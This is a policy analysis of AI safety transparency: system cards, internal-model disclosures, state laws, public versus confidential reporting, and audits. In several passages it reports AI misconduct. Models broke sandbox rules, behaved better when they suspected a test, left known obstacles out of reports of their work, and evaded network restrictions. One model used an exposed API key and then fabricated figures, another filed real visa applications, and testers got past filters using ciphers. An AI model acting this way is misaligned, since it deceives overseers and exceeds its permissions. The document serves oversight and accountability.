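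### Checking a system card from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on biology and hacking. The published results cover several of the items well and show where readers still have to trust the developer.

One test measured whether the model would break the rules of a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

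Because Anthropic disclosed the number of scenarios, readers can calculate the uncertainty. With 1,800 independent scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% is consistent with a true rate between about 2.3% and 3.9%. The improvement on Mythos 5 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the small lead over Opus 5.5 could be.

The larger doubt is whether the test reflects ordinary behaviour. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 flagged a possible test more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test could behave worse in real use. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real behaviour harder to predict, and a reader who saw only the 3.1% figure would have missed this problem.

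The biology results are harder to interpret. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth metals. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

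Participants' guesses about what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than results from people who tried working alone. The teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, so they might have done better work with better software. Although these details complicate the result, they make it more useful because an expert can use them to judge in which direction it might be wrong.

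Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second, more serious threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that he couldn't tell what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. If the threshold is a matter of judgment, a model can pass it through a series of small increases without any single result looking alarming.

Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally robust. The drop could mean that the filter blocked fewer legitimate biology requests or that it missed more harmful ones. Readers can't tell which without knowing the share of harmful requests that got through, measured on the same requests for both versions.

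Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers. METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one on sale. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to measure an ability, but it reveals little about the safeguards on the final product.

A card published on release day can't include later incidents, so it needs a dated change log. OpenAI keeps one for the GPT-6 Astra card. Its September update clarified how one test related to the model's training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. The link to training matters because a model may pass a test that resembles its training but fail a slightly different one.

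OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, also from November, includes a plain account of what got worse, which lawmakers could also require. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. They had also become easier to talk out of their refusals, which OpenAI partly corrected. Requiring developers to repeat last year's tests and report every change would make it harder for them to publish only favourable results.

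### Models used only inside the company

A system card for a released model may not describe the most capable model its developer has. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 did not cross a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps three times as fast. But that estimate was for a different, somewhat stronger model that Anthropic was using internally.

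SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes two cases from September 2026 that fall outside that duty. In the first, OpenAI dropped a planned release after tests found the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. In the second, an agent that was supposed to train offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

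Internal models can affect people who never use them. A faulty model that helps write training data or code could pass a flaw on to the next model, which may have hundreds of millions of users.

California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the act doesn't specify what goes into them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information for such reports. The proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it.

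| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from those on sale; scores on research and programming tests; share of computing spent on running them | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and how fast research is becoming automated | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Publish after a short delay; give exact figures only to auditors or regulators |
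| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage a faulty model could do | The company reveals its methods or attracts bad publicity | Publish general descriptions and share details with trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, access limits, and attempts to defeat them | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade the safeguards | Describe safeguards broadly in public and in detail over secure channels |
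| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what happens after worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether somebody is responsible for acting | A company may avoid looking closely at its own practices, or excuse them by pointing to a worse rival | Confidential reviews |

Expert scrutiny has already proved useful in practice. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But he had permission to attack those systems, which is much more access than any report would give a reader.

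For companies that won't publish everything, the paper picks out four disclosures that offer a lot for little risk:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

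The last, the share of changes that experts review, is perhaps the most informative because outsiders can follow it over time. If the share falls from 90% to 30% in a year, the company is trusting its models much more, whatever else it reports. The number needs the description of the review method beside it, since an expert could review 100% of changes by spending ten seconds on each.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. Adding a section to each system card would be easier, but it would miss internal work that doesn't lead to a particular product. A fixed date also spares the company from judging what counts as significant, although the most serious changes may happen before the next report is due.

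The paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in these reports, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since the record exposes a false statement only if someone learns the truth, and outsiders can't test a model they can't use. The paper accepts that outsiders will struggle to verify the reports, and cites an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

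### Harms to users that the frontier laws leave out

A developer could complete every item discussed so far without telling a parent whether a chatbot is safe for her son. The state laws cover weapons, attacks and loss of control. They don't require tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, fosters emotional dependence, gives bad medical advice or has unsuitable conversations with children. Ordinary users can do more about these dangers than about the ones the laws cover.

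SB 53 leaves out "downstream impacts", meaning the effects of models once people use them, partly by choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had listed them among the areas where the public lacked information, along with testing before release and safety practices. SB 53 addressed testing and safety practices, but only for catastrophic risk.

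The EU Code goes further by requiring developers to consider possible risks involving public mental health, privacy and child sexual abuse material when they draw up their list of risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that its new model's potential to encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it doesn't count, because a much older chatbot can do the same.

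Developers disclose some information about tests and risks voluntarily. In its summary of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model applied age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Parents can learn from this that the model has improved, but not how often the limits still fail.

A useful test entry on self-harm would contain the same items as one on hacking, with some changes. Conversation length is especially important, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A test of single questions may therefore miss the conversations in which people come to harm. The entry should also give separate results for teenagers and report how often the model wrongly refuses to talk to someone in distress, because a refusal can also do harm.

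California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which applies from January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

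From July 2027, these operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret on its own. If referrals double, the chatbot may be detecting distress better, attracting more distressed people, or causing more distress. The state would also need the number of users and an independent test of how many warning signs the system misses.

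Utah's HB 286, a bill introduced in 2026, would instead extend the frontier approach to children by requiring developers to publish a child protection plan alongside a plan for catastrophic risks. Officials could then compare a company's conduct towards children with its written promises, but, as with other plans that companies write for themselves, the company would decide what to promise.

States can also sue developers, as they sued OpenAI in October 2026. A suit usually comes after the harm has happened, but it can force a company to hand over internal documents that no published plan would contain.

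Anyone adding everyday harms to a frontier law should check whom the law covers. The computing power used to train a model is a plausible guide to whether it could help to make a weapon, but a poor guide to whether a product built on it will harm a teenager, because a small company can build a very engaging companion on a cheap model. It therefore makes more sense to place the duty to test for dependence or self-harm on whoever runs a product with more than a certain number of users than on whoever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's companion chatbot law already places its duties on whoever runs the product, but it sets no minimum number of users.

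### A short fact sheet for users

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, has proposed a much shorter disclosure that it calls "AI Model Facts". The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would bear some of the cost of longer disclosures, and it pitched the idea to policymakers around the country, according to Axios (2025). Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggests six entries:

- the date when the model's training data ends;
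- its release date;
- the languages it supports;
- where the company has its headquarters;
- links to the terms of service;
- results on well-established standard tests, if producing them isn't too burdensome.

The best argument for the sheet is that it answers questions users have. A user who gets a wrong answer about last month's election will understand why if she knows that the training data ended a year ago. The entries are also short and easy to check, unlike most entries in a 300-page system card.

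Perault also argues that long disclosures favour large companies, which have lawyers to write them. This is a fair objection to laws that apply to everyone, but a weak one to the state laws that followed, because their heavier duties fall only on large developers.

Perault's constitutional argument is more serious. American courts accept compelled commercial disclosures more readily when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California disclosure rules. One rule made companies assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material, and the other made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. Perault argues that a duty to speculate about future AI risks would fail for the same reason.

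That argument affects how to write a disclosure as well as whether to require one. "Testers got past the safeguard in 7 of 200 attempts" is much closer to a fact than "The risk of a catastrophe is low," which is an opinion, although a company could still object to the choice of test. A law that requires methods and counts may therefore be easier to defend than one that requires predictions, and it is also more useful to experts.

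The obvious objection to the fact sheet is that it contains no safety evidence. A model that readily gives advice on suicide methods and one that never does could have identical entries. The standard tests could cover safety, but only where well-established, uncontroversial tests already exist, and they rarely exist for new dangers. Axios also noted that a16z didn't specify who should set the standards.

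The sheet may not reach many users either, because Perault would let developers link to it from the product or the terms of service, and software shoppers almost never open such links. The facts would help more if they appeared on screen when users need them, such as the training date beside an answer about recent news.

California's SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report that, like the a16z sheet, gives the model's release date and languages. The report must also include the model's types of output, general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. The a16z sheet would be a reasonable supplement to the safety information that large developers must publish, but it can't replace that information.

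### One test result written for three readers

The same evidence can serve different people. Suppose a developer tests how often its chatbot gives a medicine dose so wrong that someone who took it would need medical attention. The technical entry might look like this, with the range of plausible true rates in brackets.

| Item | Technical entry |
|---|---|
| Danger tested | A seriously wrong dose of a common medicine |
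| Version tested | The released model, with and without a tool that looks up doses in an official database |
| Effort | 400 questions by pharmacists in everyday wording, 300 about adults and 100 about children; one attempt at each |
| Results without the tool | Adults: 9 of 300 wrong, or 3% (2–6%). Children: 15 of 100 wrong, or 15% (9–23%) |
| Threshold | No more than 5% wrong in either group, set before the test |
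| Safeguard | With the look-up tool, 3 of 300 wrong for adults, or 1% (0.3–3%), and 4 of 100 for children, or 4% (2–10%) |
| Outside testers | A hospital pharmacy repeated 100 questions with ordinary customer access and got similar results |
| Reasons for release | The tool brings both groups below 5%; this no longer holds if a customer turns it off |
| Later incidents | Two wrong doses for children, both with the tool off |

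An expert would notice that the developer's reasons for release don't show that the rate for children is under its 5% threshold. The measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. If the true rate is 4%, the developer would need around 1,500 questions about children to be reasonably sure of meeting the threshold. A regulator could ask for a larger test, and a journalist could check next year whether the measured rate had fallen.

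A company that wants to build the model into a pharmacy's website needs to know what to do. Its sheet could be much shorter:

- Without the look-up tool, the model gets about one in seven children's doses seriously wrong. With the tool, it gets about one in 25 wrong.
- The tool is off by default for business customers. Turn it on before answering questions about medicines.
- The test did not cover kidney disease, pregnancy or any language except English.
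- Repeat the test with your own instructions to the model, and report any wrong dose to the developer.

The second line is the most important because a business that read only the headline figure of 4% would assume the safeguard came with the model, and its customers would face the 15% rate.

The user needs one notice, shown only when she asks about a child's dose: "This dose may be wrong. Check the package or ask a pharmacist before giving it." The notice leaves out the error rate because she should do the same thing whether the rate is 4% or 15%. If the notice appeared under every health answer, she would probably stop reading it before she needed it.

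The user's notice gives the developer little reason to improve, since it would read the same if the error rate halved. Pressure to improve has to come from people who read the technical entry. If the developer had instead tested whether the model would help someone make a virus, the technical entry could keep the same rows, and the developer could use the sheet to warn a laboratory which legitimate requests the model would block, but the user's notice would be blank because she could do nothing about the risk.

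## Deciding what the public sees and what only regulators see

A developer can safely publish everything it knows about how often its chatbot gets a medicine dose wrong. If it published everything about a test on making viruses, it might reveal the exact wording that got past its safeguards. A disclosure law can therefore require the developer to publish some parts of a result and share other parts only with regulators.

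### Three levels of access

| Who gets the material | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Anyone can check it, compare developers and complain | Developers write guardedly, and attackers read it too |
| Vetted experts, under a confidentiality agreement | They can examine details that would be dangerous to publish | The public learns only what the agreement lets them say |
| Officials only | Developers can admit doubts without a headline | Nobody else can tell whether officials understood the material or acted on it |

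Publication lets outsiders spot problems without waiting for an official to notice them. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under that framework, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project could compare the rating with the framework because both were public. If OpenAI had filed them confidentially, only officials could have made that comparison.

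The main argument for confidentiality is that developers will be more candid if only regulators read what they write. An engineer may want to write "we are not sure our monitoring would catch this". In a public document, that sentence risks bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers will probably soften it. In a confidential report, an official can read the original sentence and ask what the company plans to do.

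A disclosure made only to regulators protects nobody if no official reads it. Suppose five developers each file a summary of internal risks every three months, and a specialist needs two weeks to examine one properly. That is 40 weeks of work a year, or roughly one full-time job. A state can easily afford this, but if it never hires the specialist, the public has no way of finding out.

Sharing information only with vetted experts can sometimes help developers fix weaknesses without first revealing them to attackers. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including disguising requests in ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

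Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute. Customers and researchers outside the agreement don't automatically learn what its members share.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Publishing a detail could help attackers if it saves them work, as the wording of a successful attack on a safeguard does. The number of successful attacks is mostly less useful to them. A published failure rate might help an attacker pick the weakest model, though he could also find it by trying a few. If a detail is dangerous, the developer can often publish it after fixing the weakness.

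In September 2026, OpenAI said it would publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour even if it hadn't fully fixed the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one case, a model looking up earnings in a Californian county found an exposed API key (a password that programs use) and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made some up. Other developers can learn from this account without seeing the key.

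A developer can also publish a range instead of an exact score, but a badly chosen range hides whether the model has reached a safety threshold. Suppose again that a developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 40%, and its model scores 46%. A published range of 40% to 60% shows that the promise applies, but with a range of 30% to 50%, readers can't tell. A law that allows ranges should therefore require one endpoint to be the developer's threshold.

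Trade secrets are, roughly, facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them. The amount of computing power a developer uses to automate its own research probably qualifies, since it reveals the company's plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures in such cases. A developer could set January's figure at 100 and report 160 in June, which would reveal a 60% increase but not the number of chips. The case for secrecy is weaker for a safeguard's failure rate, because rivals gain little from knowing it. The developer may mainly want to keep it from customers and journalists.

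In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data the company had submitted knowing that officials could disclose it. A legislature that may want to publish AI developers' filings later should therefore say so before developers start submitting them.

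Personal data is more of a problem in incident reports than in test results, because testers usually invent their questions. Removing a name may not be enough, since "a 14-year-old in a small town who died on 3 March" could identify someone. A public account could say that the user was a minor and give the quarter when the incident happened, the model and the length of the conversation, which would leave out little that would help prevent another case.

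Of the reasons for withholding information, national security is the hardest for outsiders to check, because whoever invokes it can say the evidence is secret too. It plainly justifies withholding an account of how a model solved a nuclear weapon design problem, but it could also be used to spare an official or a company embarrassment. Even when the details stay secret, the developer could publish that the test took place, who ran it, whether the result crossed the threshold, and whether it changed the release. Naming a model as dangerous might encourage spies to steal it, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it announced why Claude Opus 4 needed tighter security.

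### How the laws divide the material

| Material | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety frameworks and transparency reports | The text, with redactions and reasons for them | The same published text |
| California: summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | The summary |
| California: incident reports | Anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027 | The full report |
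| Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | A redacted summary | The full audit report |
| EU: model reports under the Code | A summary, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full report |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Privacy isn't listed, but the exception for complying with other laws presumably covers privacy laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

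Such a description helps more when it is specific. An expert would know what to ask about after reading "We removed two pages on how our monitoring detects escape attempts, because an attacker could use them," but not after reading "Removed for security reasons." The act doesn't assign any official to routinely compare the redacted document with the original. The attorney general could presumably demand the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

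Illinois handles redactions better for audits. Its emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, according to National Law Review, so they can check whether a redaction in the public summary was justified. California could similarly require developers to file unredacted copies of their frameworks with the state.

California guards the summaries of internal risk most closely. The Office of Emergency Services receives them, but only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't request them under the state's public-records law. The act lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the internal summaries. The yearly public reports don't cover them either. This is a large gap because a company's most capable models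 may be ones it hasn't released.

The Legislature explained the secrecy by saying these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold parts of a summary, but the state could safely publish a list of which developers filed one and when.

Incident reports are also closed to records requests. Legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). California doesn't appear to have published anything from these reports yet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal for submitting them but lists no results. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports listed the first yearly report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The act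 requires the office to send the report only to the Legislature and the governor, but the register has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read it.

Keeping developers anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose the office writes in its first report that it reviewed three incidents, two involving a model that deceived its developer. Readers couldn't tell whether one company had all three, or what other companies should change. If the office added the month and a description, many readers would recognise the company. Air accident investigators avoid this problem by naming the airline and publishing the causes once they finish investigating, and a later version of the law could have the office do the same for AI incidents.

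The first report may also be almost empty. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but GovAI found that the public learned about that summer's incidents only from independent researchers, AI developers, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators.

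The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got further by using his general powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When he sued the company in November, he called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", as AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. The figure of 80 is Bonta's and may include minor events, but it is striking that the reporting duty doesn't cover even the best-known incident.

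To close that gap, Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released in November, would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Licensed verifiers would also give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). All of these changes need the Legislature's approval.

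More incident reports will help only if somebody sorts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats how incident information is sorted as one of the choices that will determine how California manages these risks for years. With a 48-hour deadline, the state receives more reports written before the company understands what happened, so officials would need time to follow them up.

### Federal testing without public results

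The federal government has gone furthest in getting access to models without telling the public what it finds. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

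Private testing can protect people. An official who finds a serious danger can ask for a delay without first persuading the public, and companies may be more willing to volunteer a model if they know the results will stay private.

Outsiders can't tell officials' good decisions from bad ones. A withdrawal of nearly three weeks might mean that officials found a real danger and the developer fixed it. It might also mean that officials misread a test or wanted to pressure the company. If officials approve a dangerous model, nobody outside can point out that the test was too easy. Users can't conclude anything from a model's release either, because they don't know what tests it had to pass.

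A one-page notice would solve much of this. It could list the model, the kind of danger tested, the dates, whether officials asked for changes, and whether the developer made them. Officials could publish the framework's general criteria separately, because a criterion such as "the model must not complete this class of attack without help" doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

The administration is now setting up incident reporting too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website when a practice version failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents. It also asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for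 telling the government. Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. The public heard about the visa applications because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and companies would still make that choice if incident reports went only to federal officials.

### When a US state can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and companies can invoke that protection. Courts are most lenient towards requirements for plain, factual commercial disclosure of the kind the a16z fact sheet proposes. For other compelled speech, the state generally needs a stronger reason and must show that a narrower rule wouldn't work. A Lawfare article on these laws points out that the level of scrutiny a court chooses can decide the case, and that drafting matters more than many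 policymakers assume.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the ruling that worries drafters most. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on matters such as how they defined and policed hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that such reports made a company "express a view" on politically charged subjects rather than just describe the terms of a sale. The court suggested narrower rules that would still inform consumers, such as requiring a company to say whether it moderated a category of speech without having to define it, or to release a sample of deleted posts without having to explain the deletions.

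Perault notes that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court held that the First Amendment also limits disclosures that only officials will read. So although confidential filing can protect trade secrets, it doesn't make an unconstitutional disclosure requirement lawful.

The next important ruling will concern training data. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary might tell an illustrator where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but not whether it includes her drawings. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. The company argues that the law compels speech and violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal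 trade secrets, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

xAI has not done well so far. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and appeared sceptical. The judges cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The climate decision could matter a lot for AI safety, because climate change is at least as politically contested. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and a win for California would only keep the law in force while the case continues.

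xAI also argued in the lower court that consumers don't care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* Since so few people read disclosures, a similar argument could do real damage to a safety law that a state defends mainly as help for shoppers. In *X Corp.*, the court found the reports more extensive than necessary for informing consumers. A state can answer that its safety law exists to prevent mass deaths and to inform experts and officials, which is a stronger purpose and a more accurate one.

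That answer could make the lenient test harder to invoke, however, because the test is for commercial speech, and a document written to protect strangers looks less like information about a sale than a label does. A court might therefore apply a stricter test but also find that the state has a better reason for requiring the disclosure. The table roughly ranks safety disclosures from least to most exposed to a legal challenge.

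| Disclosure | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, restrictions on use | Very low | Simple facts about a product |
| Tests the developer ran, with methods and counts | Low | Factual, although a company may object to the choice of test |
| What happened in an incident | Low | Factual, unless the law makes the company assign blame |
| The developer's own safety framework | Moderate | The company describes its policies, as in *X Corp.*, but chooses them itself and on a less political subject |
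| Summaries of the developer's risk assessments | Moderate to high | They contain judgments, though ones the company has already made |
| Predictions of harm to society, or arguments that a risk is acceptable | High | The company must take a position on a disputed question |

Unfortunately, the justification that the European Code requires for a release belongs in the last row. A state that wants something similar could require the developer to disclose the assumptions it wrote down when it approved the release, rather than to argue for the release. The disclosure would be a factual account of what the company wrote, even if the assumptions are debatable.

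Drafters can also limit the damage if a court strikes down part of the statute. SB 53, for example, includes a clause that keeps the rest of the act in force. Such a clause works best if the statute requires developers to report test counts and incident facts under one provision and risk judgments under another, so that a court can strike down the second without the first.

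## Checking disclosures and penalising false ones

A law that requires developers to publish test counts can't ensure that the counts are true. Suppose a developer reports that testers got past a safeguard in 7 of 200 attempts. The developer could have published the same figure after running 1,000 attempts and picking the 200 in which the safeguard did best, or after testing a version with stronger safeguards than the one on sale.

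### Why outsiders can't simply repeat the tests

Researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but their results are often too imprecise to prove a developer wrong. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. That result would have been consistent with a developer's claim of either 10 hours or 60.

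Outsiders usually can't test a company's internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

The best evidence for a developer's claim is sometimes the hardest to make public. Anthropic attributed the jump in ability of its Mythos Preview model to human research rather than help from AI. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, which the company admitted it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

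Developers also make honest mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Punishing lies would therefore do little about a gap like this one, which someone has to look for.

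The table compares four ways of looking.

| Check | Who pays | What they can see | Who can suppress findings | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The developer | Records needed to check compliance | The developer can redact the public version | The auditor goes easy on a client, or approves compliance with a weak framework |
| Embedded evaluator | Donors, in METR's case | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer, through redactions | Readers have to take the evaluator's word for it |
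| Whistleblower | Nobody, though she risks her job | Whatever her work shows her | The employer, through fear or secrecy agreements | The people who know stay silent |
| Incident report | The developer | The developer's own records | The developer, by deciding the event doesn't count | Nobody notices the incident, or it falls outside the definition |

### Audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification. The act sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

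Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for hacking ability before staff start using it. An auditor asks for a list of models, the test logs and the dates when staff got access. If one test finished nine days after staff began using the model, the auditor can identify a breach that no reader of a system card could have found.

The same auditor would find nothing wrong if the framework promised tests only "where appropriate", because a compliance audit checks whether the developer kept its promises and provides little evidence of whether those promises were adequate.

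An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied this problem in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

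AI audits involve more judgment than measuring smoke, so the effect could be smaller, or auditors could be more tempted to be lenient. Either way, a state could collect the audit fee from developers and choose the auditor itself, and developers would pay about as much as before.

Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI developers. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would have wanted that protection, but if they could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers would have had a reason to make certification easy to get. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register helps exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't change who pays the remaining ones. California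 still doesn't require frontier developers to be audited.

### Embedded evaluators, and what METR found at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months with nearly the same access as an employee. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff such access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. No law required either company to admit embedded evaluators.

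METR is freer than a paid auditor to displease the companies it studies. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, a company that dislikes a review can still refuse it access in future.

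METR's reviews of Anthropic have become more thorough. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on a checklist of assurances that Anthropic filled in, and METR couldn't publish the answers. METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

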